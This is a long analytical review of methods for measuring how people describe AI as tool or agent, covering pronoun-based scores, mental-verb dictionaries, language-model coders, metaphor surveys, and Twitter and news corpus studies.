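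Many of these misses occur because AnthroScore's program blanks out the whole noun phrase, removing "coach" and "cognitive abilities" along with the AI's name. If a programmer writes "my intern Claude fixed the invoice", the program may well score only "___ fixed the invoice" and lose "intern", the one word that compares Claude to a person. Blanking out just "ChatGPT" in "ChatGPT's cognitive abilities" helps the *Living Machines* method, which then found 78% of such phrases, but not AnthroScore, because "he" and "she" can't be followed by "'s" in that position.

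With that method, a model may fill the blank with "ChatGPT" rather than a word for a person, because writers now use "hallucinate" so often about AI. Lonke and colleagues point out that this makes the borrowed human vocabulary harder to detect. They also found that human labellers agree well only on the clear cases. In one part of the data, their agreement (kappa) was 0.92 without the borderline sentences and 0.39 with them.

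"It" also has uses that "he" and "she" lack, and *Breaking the Illusion of Identity in LLM Tooling* (2026), which adapts AnthroScore to text written by AI, warns that these can lower scores whatever the content. In "ChatGPT helps to keep the tone polite", for example, a model could easily prefer to replace "ChatGPT" with "it" because "it helps to" is a stock phrase, regardless of whether ChatGPT is a thing.

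These weaknesses matter for interpreting results from ordinary language. Researchers have applied the score to a national survey of metaphors, covered in the next section, and to public discussion of language models in health. For *AI as We Describe It*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 21,773 news articles, research press releases, Reddit posts, and YouTube and TikTok videos from December 2022 to December 2024. The middle half of the scores lay below zero on all five channels, and they conclude that public discussion shows no apparent tendency to anthropomorphise.

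That conclusion is too strong. Even mildly human-like wording normally scores below zero on this measure, which also misses a lot of human-like language. The differences between channels are more informative, because these weaknesses presumably affect all channels to some degree. Scores varied most on TikTok and Reddit, where some expressions, such as "my chatbot cares about me", scored around 2 or higher. A score of 2 means that human pronouns are about seven times as probable as "it". The lowest-scoring channel is less clear, because Zhou and colleagues name research press releases in their text but news in a figure caption.

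The highest-scoring verbs in the study included "learn", but also "arrive" and "terrify". Storms arrive and spiders terrify people, so using either verb for a chatbot does not show that the speaker thinks it has a mind.

### Counting mental verbs

Dictionary methods are simpler. The Mind Perception Dictionary lists words that imply a mind, such as "understand" and "prefer", and a program counts how often a text uses them. Schweitzer and Waytz, who compiled it, found more of these words in scientific articles about primates than in articles about insects, and more in Amazon reviews of a self-moving vacuum cleaner than in reviews of a basic one. Orr and Gilead instead had 120 English speakers rate 250 common verbs on a scale up to 100, from physical to mental.

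Kächele's (2024) bachelor's thesis, *Difference in Mind Attribution of ChatGPT in Scientific Articles*, applied both lists to sentences with ChatGPT or GPT as the subject, 938 from scientific papers and 1,635 from news articles. Kächele expected journalists to attribute more mind to ChatGPT than scientists do, but the average verb rating was higher for the papers (44.8) than for the news (40.8). The dictionary count showed a difference in the same direction, but with only 33 and 21 matches it was not statistically significant.

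Scientists may score higher than journalists because of the verbs they use, not because they are readier to see a mind in ChatGPT. Journalists often reported what ChatGPT "wrote" or "said", verbs with low ratings of 27 and 38. Scientists more often wrote that a model "learned" something, which is rated 85, although in their field the word just means that a program adjusts to data. "Become" is rated 63 and "tell" 43, so "ChatGPT became popular" counts as more mental than "ChatGPT told me a secret". The dictionary also includes "predict", although predicting the next word is literally what a language model does. The scoring program uses only the subject and its verb, so "ChatGPT does not understand irony" counts as crediting ChatGPT with understanding.

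Kächele concludes that both lists need revising for AI. Jo Mackiewicz and Jeanine Aune's study of news writing supports this. According to News From The States, they found that even the word "learns" did not always imply, in context, that the technology was like a person.

*Generative AI, large language models, and their agentic framing in news media* reports that 45.5% of articles centred on language models presented the technology as agentic, but only 8.8% did so in explicitly mental terms. So even a better list of mental verbs would probably miss most of the agentic articles.

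Software can also learn from sentences that people have labelled. Shardlow, Williams and colleagues (2025) took this approach in *Exploring Supervised Approaches to the Detection of Anthropomorphic Language*, using 4,340 sentences from abstracts and news. Lonke and colleagues report that the labellers found explicit anthropomorphism in 3.7% of the sentences and ambiguous cases in 19.3%. Software trained on such labels can take context into account, but it mostly has to reproduce human guesses about ambiguous sentences.

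### A language model as the coder

Someone who writes "I haven't told anyone this" to a chatbot seems to treat it as a confidant, even though the sentence applies no mental verb to the chatbot. Yan, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Who Attributes a Mind to Whom?*, consider word lists too coarse for such cases. They wrote a codebook that counts both this sentence and "What do you think?" as attributing a mind to the assistant, and had a language model apply the codebook.

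Agarwal, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Frictionless Love*, used a language model to run MIP, the step-by-step procedure for finding metaphorical words. They collected 248,830 posts from seven Reddit communities about AI companions, which are chatbots that people use as friends or partners. LLaMA-3.3, a model with 70 billion parameters, extracted 8,207 interactions between a person and a companion. The prompt casts the model as "an expert linguist in metaphor analysis", takes it through the MIP steps and adds three more:

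1. Score each word or short phrase from 0 (literal) to 3 (strongly metaphorical).
2. If the AI is the main subject, choose the metaphorical unit that best describes it as a role, an object, a natural force or a familiar experience.
3. Complete the sentence "AI is like ... because ...".

One user wrote, "Leo as my bestie suggested this movie as a distraction." The model scored "my bestie" at 2 and labeled the role "friend". This is a reasonable use of the procedure, since the user called Leo a bestie.

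Other cases are much further from MIP. In one of the prompt's examples, a companion named Riku tells the user to meet real people, and the sample answer is "mentor". No word in the post means "mentor" or anything like it. Agarwal and colleagues inferred the role from what Riku did, and their example teaches the model to do the same. The model then classifies the chatbot's behaviour, and the user may never have thought of Riku as a mentor. The instructions are also inconsistent about weak metaphors, since the paper reports keeping only scores of 2 and 3 while the prompt also allows scores of 1.

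To group the roles, the researchers used software to cluster the model's reasons, then merged the 18 clusters into ten roles by hand. "Friend" covered 36% of the interactions, "romantic partner" 31% and "coach" 13%. None of the ten roles is a tool, although the prompt allowed objects. This is weak evidence about chatbot users in general, because the researchers chose communities devoted to social companions and left out those about coding and writing assistants.

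They also report signs of disrupted daily life in 25% of interactions with coach-like companions, a higher rate than for most other companion roles. They used LLaMA to infer both the role and the disruption from the same posts, so some of the association could come from how the model classifies posts.

The human check of the roles was fairly lenient. The research team labelled 50 interactions, and six raters with master's degrees then judged whether the model's role suited each one, with three raters per interaction. Agreement among raters was high (0.83 on Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters), and the reported accuracy was 94%. But accepting a suggested answer is easier than arriving at it independently. A rater who saw "mentor" next to Riku's advice could reasonably approve it, and might have approved "friend" or "parent" too. The raters also did not check whether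 the model had picked out the right metaphorical words.

An AI assistant may not be a neutral coder of how people talk about AI assistants. Companies train assistants in how to describe themselves, and a model trained to deny having feelings might mark "Leo missed me" as metaphorical more readily than a human coder would. Agarwal and colleagues do not test for this, and the evidence from other studies is indirect.

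Yan and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic similar to kappa. Two human coders reached 0.90 on whether a user's message attributes a mind to the assistant. Adding the language model as a third coder lowered alpha to 0.80, which is respectable, but the test had only 30 messages, of which six or seven were positive. Language models wrote the messages, playing both user and assistant.

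The same study shows how much models differ in their own talk about minds. Describing the simulated user as anxious about attachment raised mind attribution by 2 percentage points when one model played the user and by 24 when another did. Instructing the assistant to be sycophantic made it attribute a mind to itself far more often. Researchers therefore have reason to check whether their results change with a different model or prompt, although these findings are not evidence of biased coding.

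Zhou and colleagues compared two models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5, on 500 items to look for bias specific to one of them, and found good agreement. But the models were coding health topics and risks, which is easier to do neutrally. Both models are assistants, so the comparison could not reveal a bias they share. A more direct test would give human coders and the model sentences that differ only in their subject, such as "Claude refused", "Priya refused" and "the bank refused". If the model's codes differed from the human coders' only when the subject was an AI, that would be good evidence of bias.

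## Studies that ask people to complete "AI is like ..."

Researchers can also ask people to supply a metaphor, usually by completing a sentence such as "AI is like ... because ...". The answers, called elicited metaphors, are much easier to work with than forum posts. Every answer is about AI, so the analyst doesn't have to pick it out from dozens of unrelated metaphorical words, and the "because" often shows which features of the source the person had in mind. A drawback is that someone who has never compared AI to anything has to think of a comparison on the spot.

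### A survey of the American public

The largest study of this kind collected metaphors from 12,933 people in the United States, in twelve monthly samples between May 2023 and August 2024. Participants gave a metaphor for AI in their own words before rating how much they trusted AI and how willing they were to adopt it. About 11,800 of the metaphors were usable.

The survey's researchers used a language model and clustering software to group answers with similar meanings, then refined the groups by hand until they had 20. The largest were tool (10%), brain (10%), search engine (9%), assistant (8%) and robot (8%). Much smaller groups included teacher (3%), friend (2%), god (1%) and thief (0.5%). The 20 groups contain 10,629 answers, so roughly a tenth of the usable answers apparently fitted no group.

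The researchers then scored each answer for human-likeness, warmth and competence. They measured human-likeness with AnthroScore (the pronoun test), after expanding short answers such as "a teacher" to "AI is a teacher", and counted an answer as human-like if it scored above zero. For warmth and competence, they measured how close an answer was in meaning to words that people associate with each quality, on a scale from −1 to 1.

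Over the period, the share of human-like metaphors rose by 34% and average warmth by 41%, while average competence fell by 8%. These are relative changes, so if 20 of every 100 metaphors had counted as human-like in the first month, a 34% rise would bring the number to about 27. Average warmth was around 0.1, so a 41% rise amounts to a few hundredths of a point. Comparisons with assistants, teachers, friends, children, robots and gods became more common, while comparisons with computers, search engines and synthesizers (things that combine existing material into something new) became rarer.

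Each sample consisted of different people, so the trend could come from people changing their minds or from new users with different ideas. It could also come from some participants repeating marketing language, since "assistant" is a common metaphor in AI marketing, as Scientific American's *Is ChatGPT a Drug?* points out. The data end in August 2024, four months after the previous sample, and can't show whether the rise has continued.

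The pronoun test suits these answers better than it suits ordinary prose, because in "AI is a teacher" it blanks out only "AI" and keeps the noun that matters. But phrasing can still decide the result. One participant wrote that AI is "like having a personal assistant". Nobody says "she is like having a personal assistant", so this answer would probably count as not human-like, although "AI is a personal assistant" probably would. This may partly explain why the animal group had a larger share of human-like answers than the assistant group. (Pet owners who call a dog "he" may explain the rest.)

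### What the metaphors predict

The researchers also tested how well the metaphors predict trust in AI and willingness to adopt it. Demographics, the month and how often people used AI chatbots together accounted for 12% of the variation in trust and 10% of the variation in willingness to adopt. Knowing which of the 20 groups a person's metaphor belonged to added only 3 and 2 percentage points. Adding the scores for human-likeness, warmth and competence brought the totals to 21% and 18%, and most of that increase came from warmth and competence.

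That is a respectable result for a single sentence per person, though it leaves about four fifths of the variation unexplained. It is weaker evidence about whether people see AI as a tool or an agent. A participant who called AI "a wise old friend" that gives very helpful advice was approving of it, and one who wrote "shoddy thief" was not, so the first would be expected to trust AI more. The warmth score presumably reflects much of this approval, whatever the person thinks AI is. The order of the questions may also have strengthened the link, since somebody who has just called AI a thief might feel bound to rate it low on trust.

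Older participants gave more human-like metaphors than younger ones and trusted AI more, but women gave more than men and trusted it less. One possible reason is that a human-like metaphor can compare AI to a friend or a thief, and people draw opposite conclusions about trust from the two.

### What a group's name leaves open

The answers that the researchers print as typical of each of the 20 groups don't support counting the groups "tool", "search engine" and "computer" as people who see AI as a tool, and "assistant", "teacher" and "friend" as people who see it as an agent.

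In the search engine group, one participant wrote that AI is "like if google pretended to be a human". The remark seems to mean that the human manner is fake and there is only a search engine behind it, although pretending is something an agent does, usually on purpose. "Google" could also refer to the company, which can itself pretend. Another participant in the group compared AI with Google and then wrote that it finds "what it thinks is the best answer", which credits AI with a belief, at least if read literally.

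The computer group has one of the lowest shares of human-like answers, but one of its members described "a computer deciding exactly how to research and respond to a prompt" and said it was "actively thinking". A coder could record this answer as a tool because of the noun or as an agent with a mind because of the verbs. Neither choice is obviously right, since people have long said that computers "decide" things without meaning much by it.

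The library group includes "a librarian that can recite information about every book on the shelves". People look things up for themselves in a library, whereas a librarian does it for them. The clustering software put the two together because they are close in topic, without accounting for the difference between a person and a building.

In two other groups, the same label covers answers that treat AI as an agent and answers that treat it as a tool. One member of the synthesizer group compared AI to a painter who receives canvas, paint and a subject and then creates the picture. Another called it "an extension of my artistic abilities", which makes the participant the painter and AI something like the brush. In the thief group, one person accused AI of trying to pass off other people's work as original. Another compared it to "tracing over someone else's art" and then "calling it completely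 your own", which makes the user the thief and AI the means of the theft. Researchers studying responsibility would want to separate these last two answers.

Some answers are not metaphors. "A computer predicting the next word" is a fair literal description of a language model, and a participant who writes it may be declining to make a comparison. Keeping such answers is a strength of the survey, but it means the 7% in the computer group include both people making a comparison and people stating what they take to be a fact.

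The printed examples don't show how often a label is misleading, because the researchers chose them to illustrate the groups. Most answers in the tool group may well describe tools. Someone would have to code each of the 11,800 answers for who does what to find out.

### Students and school pupils

Jin, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *High heels, compass, spider-man, or drug?*, asked a narrower question. They had 277 international postgraduates in the United Kingdom give a metaphor for the role of generative AI in their academic writing. The students produced 53 different metaphors, which the researchers sorted into four categories:

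- technical support, such as checking grammar (high heels)
- text development, such as organising an argument (a compass)
- transformative potential, such as grasping ideas from another discipline (Spider-Man)
- threat (a drug)

The categories group metaphors by what AI contributes to the writing, so tools and agents can fall into the same category. According to Scientific American, technical support includes a language tutor and an editor along with make-up, a packaging machine and a measuring tape. Text development includes a compass and a bus driver. Help with the surface of a text therefore covers both a measuring tape, which does nothing until somebody picks it up, and a tutor, who notices mistakes that the student didn't ask about.

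Jin and colleagues conclude that most of the students saw AI as transformative and as more than just a writing tool. This doesn't imply that most of them saw it as an agent. The transformative category includes Spider-Man and a teacher, but also a bridge and a spaceship, which are equipment that takes people somewhere only when they decide to go, so "more than a tool" here means a tool that changes the work a great deal.

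Unlike the American survey, this study included a check that the students' metaphors matched how they used AI. The researchers interviewed 24 of the students and asked for screenshots of their exchanges with it. If a student calls AI a compass and the screenshots show requests for an outline, that is good evidence that the metaphor describes real use. But it isn't evidence of what the student thinks a chatbot is, because a student could ask ChatGPT for an outline whether they believe it understands the essay or believe it is a sophisticated autocomplete.

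*Metaphorical perceptions of secondary school students* (Özbay, 2026) reports more recent answers. In November and December 2025, 332 pupils aged 14 to 18 at four schools in Artvin, Türkiye, completed the sentence "Generative artificial intelligence is like … because …". The most common comparisons were with sources of knowledge such as books and encyclopedias (18.4%), with humans, brains or wise people (17.8%), with teachers (12.3%) and with assistants (12.0%). The study's ten categories add up to 312 pupils, leaving 20 unaccounted for.

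Özbay's categories mix tools with agents even more openly. The category "creativity/production/enjoyment" includes both a pen and a painter, and the theme of AI as a "supportive and assisting tool" includes a secretary, a friend and a psychologist. A pupil who wrote that AI is like a friend "because it is always there for us" was therefore counted as describing a tool. Two outside experts reviewed the finished categories and agreed very closely (a kappa of 0.92), but that doesn't show that a secretary belongs under tools. Like the raters who checked LLaMA's roles for AI companions, they were also checking answers they had been given.

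The pupils' reasons are more useful than the categories. One pupil compared AI to a dictionary "because it knows the meaning of everything". Dictionaries only contain meanings, so the reason is more agent-like than the noun. Another compared it to a human "because it finds solutions to problems". A pocket calculator also does this, so here the reason is less agent-like than the noun. In both cases, a coder who read only the noun would get a different result from one who also read the reason. Pronouns can't show whether the pupils thought of AI as a person or a thing, because they presumably wrote in Turkish, which has a single pronoun for "he", "she" and "it".

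### Agency, autonomy and animacy

Chin, Desai and colleagues (2023), in *Like My Aunt Dorothy*, came closest to coding what the other studies leave out. Thirty-four people aged 50 to 64 and 24 aged 65 to 80 each spent about two hours in a simulated home, where a voice assistant called RAVA talked them through games on a tablet and asked how the games had gone. Half of each age group heard a formal version that referred to itself as "RAVA", and the other half an informal one that said "I". A researcher in another room operated the smart speaker from a script, but participants learned this only at the end. An interviewer then asked them to complete "RAVA is like a ...?" as many times as they wished.

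To code the answers, Chin and colleagues defined three properties:

- agency: how far the assistant can act or make decisions on a user's behalf for social purposes
- autonomy: how far it can direct its own behaviour without an outside stimulus
- animacy: how far it is alive or able to move around

One of these can apply without the others, which is why there are three. For example, a mushroom is alive but makes no decisions for anybody. A robot vacuum cleaner moves around and steers itself but doesn't deal with other people on its owner's behalf.

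The researchers did not report the three properties separately. They combined them into four types of metaphor: static objects (an alarm clock, a keyboard, a mushroom), technology that moves (a Roomba), intelligent technology (Alexa, or HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*) and people (a librarian, "my aunt Dorothy"). This grouping loses much of the information. Static objects include both an alarm clock, which goes off while its owner is asleep, and a keyboard, which does nothing unless someone presses a key. The second type covers anything from a remote-controlled car to a Roomba, although they differ in autonomy. Intelligent technology includes both Alexa, which waits for a command, and HAL, which kills astronauts to protect its mission. Drones appear in the descriptions of two types.

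The top type includes some comparisons that don't describe a second agent. One participant called RAVA "the voice in my head", and a few said it was like themselves. Chin and colleagues count these as comparisons with a person and therefore as having all three properties. But they also suggest that these participants saw the assistant as an extension of their own thinking. If so, these participants saw it as at least as close to a notebook as to another person.

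People were the most common comparison overall, followed by intelligent technology. Older participants tended to compare the formal version to professionals such as librarians and the informal one to friends and relatives. Younger participants showed no such difference. However, there were only about a dozen older people per version, and the two versions were fairly similar in formality. When 145 other people rated recordings on a scale from 1 (informal) to 7 (formal), the formal version averaged 5.27 and the informal one 3.99, about the middle of the scale.

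Still, if the result holds up, it weakens the case for reading a metaphor as a direct report of what a person believes AI to be. The two versions had the same voice, job and content, so a participant who says "librarian" after one and "my sister" after the other may be describing the manner of the conversation. Both comparisons are to people, and we can't tell from either whether the participant thought RAVA wanted anything.

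### One scale or several

Chin and colleagues drew partly on the "great chain of being", an old ranking with lifeless objects at the bottom and God at the top, which Lakoff and Mark Turner used in their work on metaphor. *Assistant, Parrot, or Colonizing Loudspeaker?* (Gupta, Atef and colleagues, 2024) similarly places metaphors for AI along a dimension of anthropomorphism. The dimension is meant to aid classroom discussion, and it does this well, because people who disagree about where a parrot belongs will soon be discussing what parrots understand. It works less well as a measure, because a metaphor like "colonizing loudspeaker" is hard to place when it combines an object with something that people do.

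The alternative is to code each answer for the five things that "agent-like" can mean. The table does this for five answers from the American survey, ordered roughly as they would fall on a scale from calculator to god. A cell is marked "not stated" if the answer gives no clear indication either way.

| AI is like ... | Causes events | Acts without direction | Has goals or beliefs | Feels | Bears responsibility |
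|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a calculator that "still needs input" | yes | no | not stated | not stated | not stated |
| a human brain that "operates without emotions" | not stated | not stated | yes (implied) | no | not stated |
| a child, "happy to provide output" and "proud of it" | yes | not stated | not stated | yes | not stated |
| a thief who tries to pass off others' work as original | yes | not stated | yes | not stated | yes (implied) |
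| a deity that makes informed decisions but lacks empathy | yes | yes (implied) | yes | no | not stated |

The deity is at the top of the scale and the child is well below it, but only the child has feelings. The brain has no natural place on the scale because it is part of a person. If people who used to compare AI to children began to compare it to gods, a single score would rise and the analyst would report that people saw AI as more agent-like, which would be true of its ability to make decisions but not of its feelings.

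Gupta and colleagues describe a case that shows why this matters outside surveys. In May 2023, a teacher at Texas A&M University pasted students' essays into ChatGPT and asked whether it had written them. ChatGPT wrongly said that it had, and the teacher failed the students. The researchers attribute this to the teacher imagining ChatGPT as a being with knowledge of its past. That seems right but incomplete, because the teacher was also using ChatGPT as a plagiarism detector and might have completed the sentence with "a lie detector" or "a metal detector". Either answer would rank near the bottom of a scale of human-likeness. The teacher's mistake was one specific belief, that the program remembers what it has written, and researchers can record it only with a scheme that covers beliefs separately.

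Coding each property separately also has a drawback. Nearly half the cells in the table are marked "not stated", because people who write one sentence about AI don't cover all five properties. If more people mentioned feelings one year than the year before, more of them might believe AI has feelings, or the topic might just have been in the news. A single human-likeness score has no such blanks because it doesn't record each property, so it is practical to track from month to month and can reasonably show whether comparisons with people are becoming more common. Separate codes are still better for studying whether people see AI as a tool or an agent, because they show which properties people didn't mention.

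### What the question does to the answer

Most of these studies allow one comparison per person. Someone who uses AI as a spell-checker at work and as company in the evening has to pick one, and the researcher never learns about the other. This probably happens often. Chin and colleagues cite earlier work in which people switched metaphors for a voice assistant depending on the task, and other work in which the same users sometimes treated it as an object and sometimes as something human-like. The Harvard technology researcher Emily Weinstein told Scientific American that assigning a single metaphor to a new technology risks oversimplifying it. Gupta and colleagues give a related example from teaching. Comparing electric current to flowing water helps students, but teachers need a second metaphor when somebody wonders how the water gets into the wires.

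Chin and colleagues avoided the problem by accepting any number of answers. *Fear and Awe* (2025) went further and had students, academics and support staff at an Australian university discuss their metaphors in workshops. Discussion lets people say which parts of a comparison they mean, but it also lets them influence one another. Workshops are therefore better for learning what a metaphor can mean to people than for counting how many people hold it.

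Asking people for a metaphor also invites them to be interesting. One student compared AI to high heels because it makes the writing look "noble and elegant", with the occasional fall "flat on my face". The comparison is funny and describes a risk accurately, but the student probably does not think about footwear while using ChatGPT. A participant in the American survey compared AI to an uncle who is right half of the time. A coder would record this as a personification, although it conveys only that AI talks a lot and is often wrong. People who are trying to be funny have a reason to compare AI to a person, since that makes a funnier answer than comparing it to a database. This could inflate the count of agent-like answers, though no study here measures by how much.

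The wording of the question also matters. Gupta and colleagues cite Andersen's argument that "artificial intelligence" is itself a metaphor that people often fail to notice. Participants asked what artificial intelligence is like have therefore just read a word for a mental ability. Brains are one of the two largest groups in the American survey, and humans, brains and wise people make up the second-largest category among the Turkish pupils. Many people may really think of a chatbot as a brain, or the word "intelligence" may have led them to name the thing it is usually found in.

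"AI" also covers much more than the assistant somebody uses. Some participants in the American survey answered with the Terminator, and presumably they were not describing the program that fixes their emails. The survey recorded how often people used chatbots but did not ask them for a metaphor for any particular one. Jin and colleagues asked about a single activity, and Chin and colleagues asked about a device that participants had just used for an hour, so their answers are more likely to concern an assistant the person knows. A fairly cheap experiment could separate views of AI in general from views of a particular assistant. Researchers could ask a random third of the participants to complete "Artificial intelligence is like ...", another third to complete "AI chatbots are like ...", and the rest to complete the sentence with the name of the assistant they used last. If brains and Terminators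 became less common from the first group to the third, much of what these surveys record would reflect the phrase "artificial intelligence" rather than people's views of ChatGPT.

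## Studies of what people write unprompted

When people post about an AI assistant unprompted, they choose their own wording, without a survey question that might suggest ideas to them. But there are far too many posts for researchers to read, and the rule they use to pick sentences can determine much of the result.

### ChatGPT on Twitter in its first months

Heaton, Nichele and colleagues (2024), in *ChatGPT says no*, examined 88,058 English-language tweets posted between ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022 and 6 March 2023, a week before OpenAI launched GPT-4. They wanted to know whether Twitter users presented ChatGPT as a social actor, roughly a participant that does things and can get credit or blame for them. The result is early, since nobody in the sample had known the program for much more than three months.

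A search for "ChatGPT" alone returned over 3 million tweets for a single day, so the researchers kept only tweets that also contained "algorithm", "model", "LLM" or "large language model" (the type of program behind ChatGPT), or "@openai", OpenAI's account. This rule favours people with a technical interest and people addressing the company, and would exclude a tweet such as "chatgpt wrote my best man speech lol".

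They then worked roughly like this:

1. Have software label each word as a noun, a verb and so on.
2. Collect the clauses in which a verb comes directly after "ChatGPT", and count these as active.
3. Collect the clauses in which a verb comes directly before "by ChatGPT", and count these as passive.
4. Rank the verbs in each of three periods by how strongly they go with the name, and interpret the tweets that contain the top ten, using van Leeuwen's social actor categories.

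| Period | Active | Passive | Sum | Total as printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November and December 2022 | 5,160 | 212 | 5,372 | 5,372 |
| January 2023 | 4,346 | 135 | 4,481 | 4,881 |
| February and March 2023 | 5,609 | 163 | 5,772 | 5,772 |
| All three | 15,115 | 510 | 15,625 | 15,625 |

The paper prints the January total as 4,881, but 4,346 and 135 make 4,481. The overall total of 15,625 is correct only with 4,481, so 4,881 is presumably a misprint that affects no other figure. Active clauses make up 96.7% of the overall total, a share the paper gives as 96% in one place and 97% in another.

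Heaton and colleagues report a lower headline figure, with users presenting ChatGPT as a social actor in 87% of cases. The higher figure is based on grammar alone, so it includes about 1,514 clauses that have ChatGPT as their subject but don't show it doing anything, such as "ChatGPT has been trained on a vast amount of text data". To get the lower figure, the researchers subtracted these from the active clauses, which left 13,601.

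The correction looks much too small. "Be" was the most frequent verb after the name in every period and accounted for 9,157 clauses, or 61% of the active ones. A clause like "ChatGPT is writing my essay" could present ChatGPT as a doer, but "ChatGPT is down" and "ChatGPT is a language model" would not, and the reported method does not remove such clauses. If none of the "be" clauses counted, the share of agent construals would fall from 87% to 38% or a little less, and the true figure is presumably somewhere in between. "Write", the verb quoted most often in this debate, comes directly after the name in only 197 clauses.

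A larger problem is that Heaton and colleagues studied only clauses with ChatGPT as the subject, apart from the few hundred with "by ChatGPT". Suppose four people tweet:

- "I used ChatGPT to debug this"
- "I ran my essay through ChatGPT"
- "ChatGPT is down again"
- "ChatGPT wrote my cover letter"

The first two tweets present ChatGPT as a tool, and the method ignores both. It counts the third and fourth as active and reports that 100% of the clauses are active. Describing ChatGPT as a tool in the most ordinary way, with "I used", has no effect on the result. Also, although all 88,058 tweets mention ChatGPT, at least 72,000 contain none of the 15,625 clauses that the method counted. The 87% is therefore not the share of users, or even of tweets, that presented ChatGPT as an agent.

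Counting the verb next to the name can also identify the wrong doer. One tweet that the researchers cite to show ChatGPT's active role begins "I had @OpenAI's ChatGPT write a backstory". In this wording, ChatGPT does the writing, but explicitly at the person's direction, much as someone has a garage change the tyres.

The interpretation of single verbs is also debatable. Users wrote that ChatGPT "seems pretty good at completing short answer questions" and "seems like it can be a good education tool". Heaton and colleagues take "seem" to show that users perceived ChatGPT as more than a neutral language model, though they add that the verb signals a tentative first impression. But people also use "seem" to evaluate ordinary machines, as in "the new dishwasher seems pretty good at glasses", and the second tweet even calls ChatGPT a tool. A few tweets do support Heaton and colleagues' reading,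 such as one saying that ChatGPT "seems to have the opinion" that one branch of physics is more fundamental than another, though that tweet attributes a belief to ChatGPT through the word "opinion" rather than "seems".

By contrast, they conclude that tweets asking whether ChatGPT "knows C++" present it as an information resource, not a social actor. That reading is sensible, since people also say that a phone knows where they are. But they then counted a mental verb as tool-like and a product review as agent-like, and the paper reports no test of whether a second coder would have made the same choices.

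"Announce" became one of the strongest verbs in February and March 2023, with 81 clauses such as "ChatGPT announced subscription plan". The researchers suggest that users may have begun to see ChatGPT as more proactive. A simpler explanation is that OpenAI launched a subscription that February and people used the product's name to mean the company. Such metonymy is not evidence about whether the program can announce things.

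The passive clauses cause the opposite problem. Heaton and colleagues treat "This tweet was written by ChatGPT" as playing down ChatGPT's role and making it more like a tool. Although the sentence puts the tweet first, it names ChatGPT as the writer, and nobody would say that a tweet was written by a keyboard. Other passives are closer to tool construals, such as "powered by ChatGPT", which people wrote about products from Microsoft and Snapchat. There are only 510 passives in total, so reclassifying them would hardly change the overall figure.

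A comparison with other software would make the result much easier to interpret. English clauses are mostly active, and Heaton and colleagues concede that Twitter's limit of 280 characters may have encouraged short active sentences. If tweets about Excel or Google Maps, selected in the same way, were 90% active, ChatGPT's 96.7% would be unremarkable. The study shows that early users readily made ChatGPT the subject of many kinds of verbs, but not that they did so more readily than they would for a spreadsheet.

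### News writing as a comparison

Unlike Twitter users, journalists write about AI products for editors and for readers who may never have tried them. In *Anthropomorphizing Artificial Intelligence*, Jeanine Aune, Matthew Baker, Jo Mackiewicz and Jordan Smith (2025) count the mental verbs that follow "AI" and "ChatGPT" in News on the Web, which NEIGRIHMS Library (2026) describes as a collection of over 20 billion words from 20 countries.

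According to Holistic News' *You Think AI Knows What It's Doing. That Illusion Can Be Dangerous*, the most frequent verb with "AI" was "needs", which appeared 661 times, while "ChatGPT knows" appeared 32 times. Typical sentences with "needs", such as "AI needs large amounts of data", describe a requirement rather than a wish. A program that only counted mental verbs would therefore misclassify hundreds of remarks about data as remarks about a mind.

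Aune and Mackiewicz found less humanising language than they had expected, according to News From The States. Still, the counts of 661 and 32 are hard to interpret without knowing how often the articles mention AI and ChatGPT at all. The team also suggested, SciTechDaily reports, that researchers test whether "infrequent usage has an outsized effect" on how people think about AI.

Dennis Nguyen and Magdalena Wischnewski (2026) come closer to separating agency from mind in *Generative AI, large language models, and their agentic framing in news media*. They collected 18,032 articles published from 2022 to 2024 by 15 outlets in Europe, Asia, North America and the Middle East, and identified 1,631 that centred on language models. They then used software to find 2,188 sentences with a language model as the grammatical subject. Coders judged whether each sentence presented the model as agentic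 and, with the help of the Mind Perception Dictionary, whether it described the model in mental terms. The coders agreed reasonably well on both judgements (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.76 and 0.78).

The 45.5% of articles with agentic wording and the 8.8% with explicitly mental wording come from two separate codings. Roughly four out of five agentic articles described the model as doing something but not as thinking. The coders found no sentences that attributed feelings or experiences to it. This pattern fits the distinction between causing events and having beliefs better than any result from Twitter. It suggests that journalists mostly write about language models as they write about markets or storms, which they describe as acting but not as thinking.

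Nguyen and Wischnewski also found that mental wording can serve opposite purposes. Some journalists used it when repeating companies' claims, some as shorthand for an explanation, and some to attack the technology, as when they called chatbots "bullshitters". That insult denies that chatbots are reliable, but it still personifies them by implying that they don't care about the truth. Outright denials of agency were rare, making up about 6% of the sentences with a model as the subject.

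The table shows that the 45.5% for news and the 87% for Twitter measure different things, so they are not evidence that Twitter users are nearly twice as likely to see an agent. The table also includes a result from Shardlow and colleagues, who labelled a year of news articles about language technology.

| Study | What the researchers counted | Out of what | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heaton and colleagues | clauses presenting ChatGPT as a social actor | clauses with "ChatGPT" plus a verb, or a verb plus "by ChatGPT" | 87% |
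| Nguyen and Wischnewski | articles with agentic wording | articles centred on language models | 45.5% |
| Nguyen and Wischnewski | articles with agentic wording in mental terms | articles centred on language models | 8.8% |
| Shardlow and colleagues | articles with any anthropomorphic description of AI | news articles about language technology | 88% |

The last two rows both concern news but differ by a factor of ten, partly because Shardlow and colleagues counted a much wider range of wording. Article length also contributes, because one sentence is enough for an article to count. If 23% of sentences contain wording that might be anthropomorphic, which is about the rate in their labelled sentences when ambiguous ones are included, an eight-sentence article has an 88% chance of containing at least one (assuming sentences are independent). On that basis, almost any long text about AI, including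 one that argues against anthropomorphism, will count as anthropomorphic.

### Diaries and Replika

Tweets and headlines offer only a sentence or two by each writer. *Simulated selves* (Ponton and Mantello, 2026) applied transitivity analysis to longer accounts by people who had talked to a companion program. Ten students at Ritsumeikan University in Japan wrote about 20,000 words of diaries over four weeks. The study compared these diaries with two threads on r/Replika, a Reddit community for users of the companion app Replika. One thread dates from just after the company restricted erotic role-play, when many posters were upset.

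Ponton and Mantello selected a few passages from this material and coded who does, feels and says what in each. They present the Replika threads as extreme cases and make no claim about everyday users. The study can therefore show what kinds of wording people use, but not how common each kind is.

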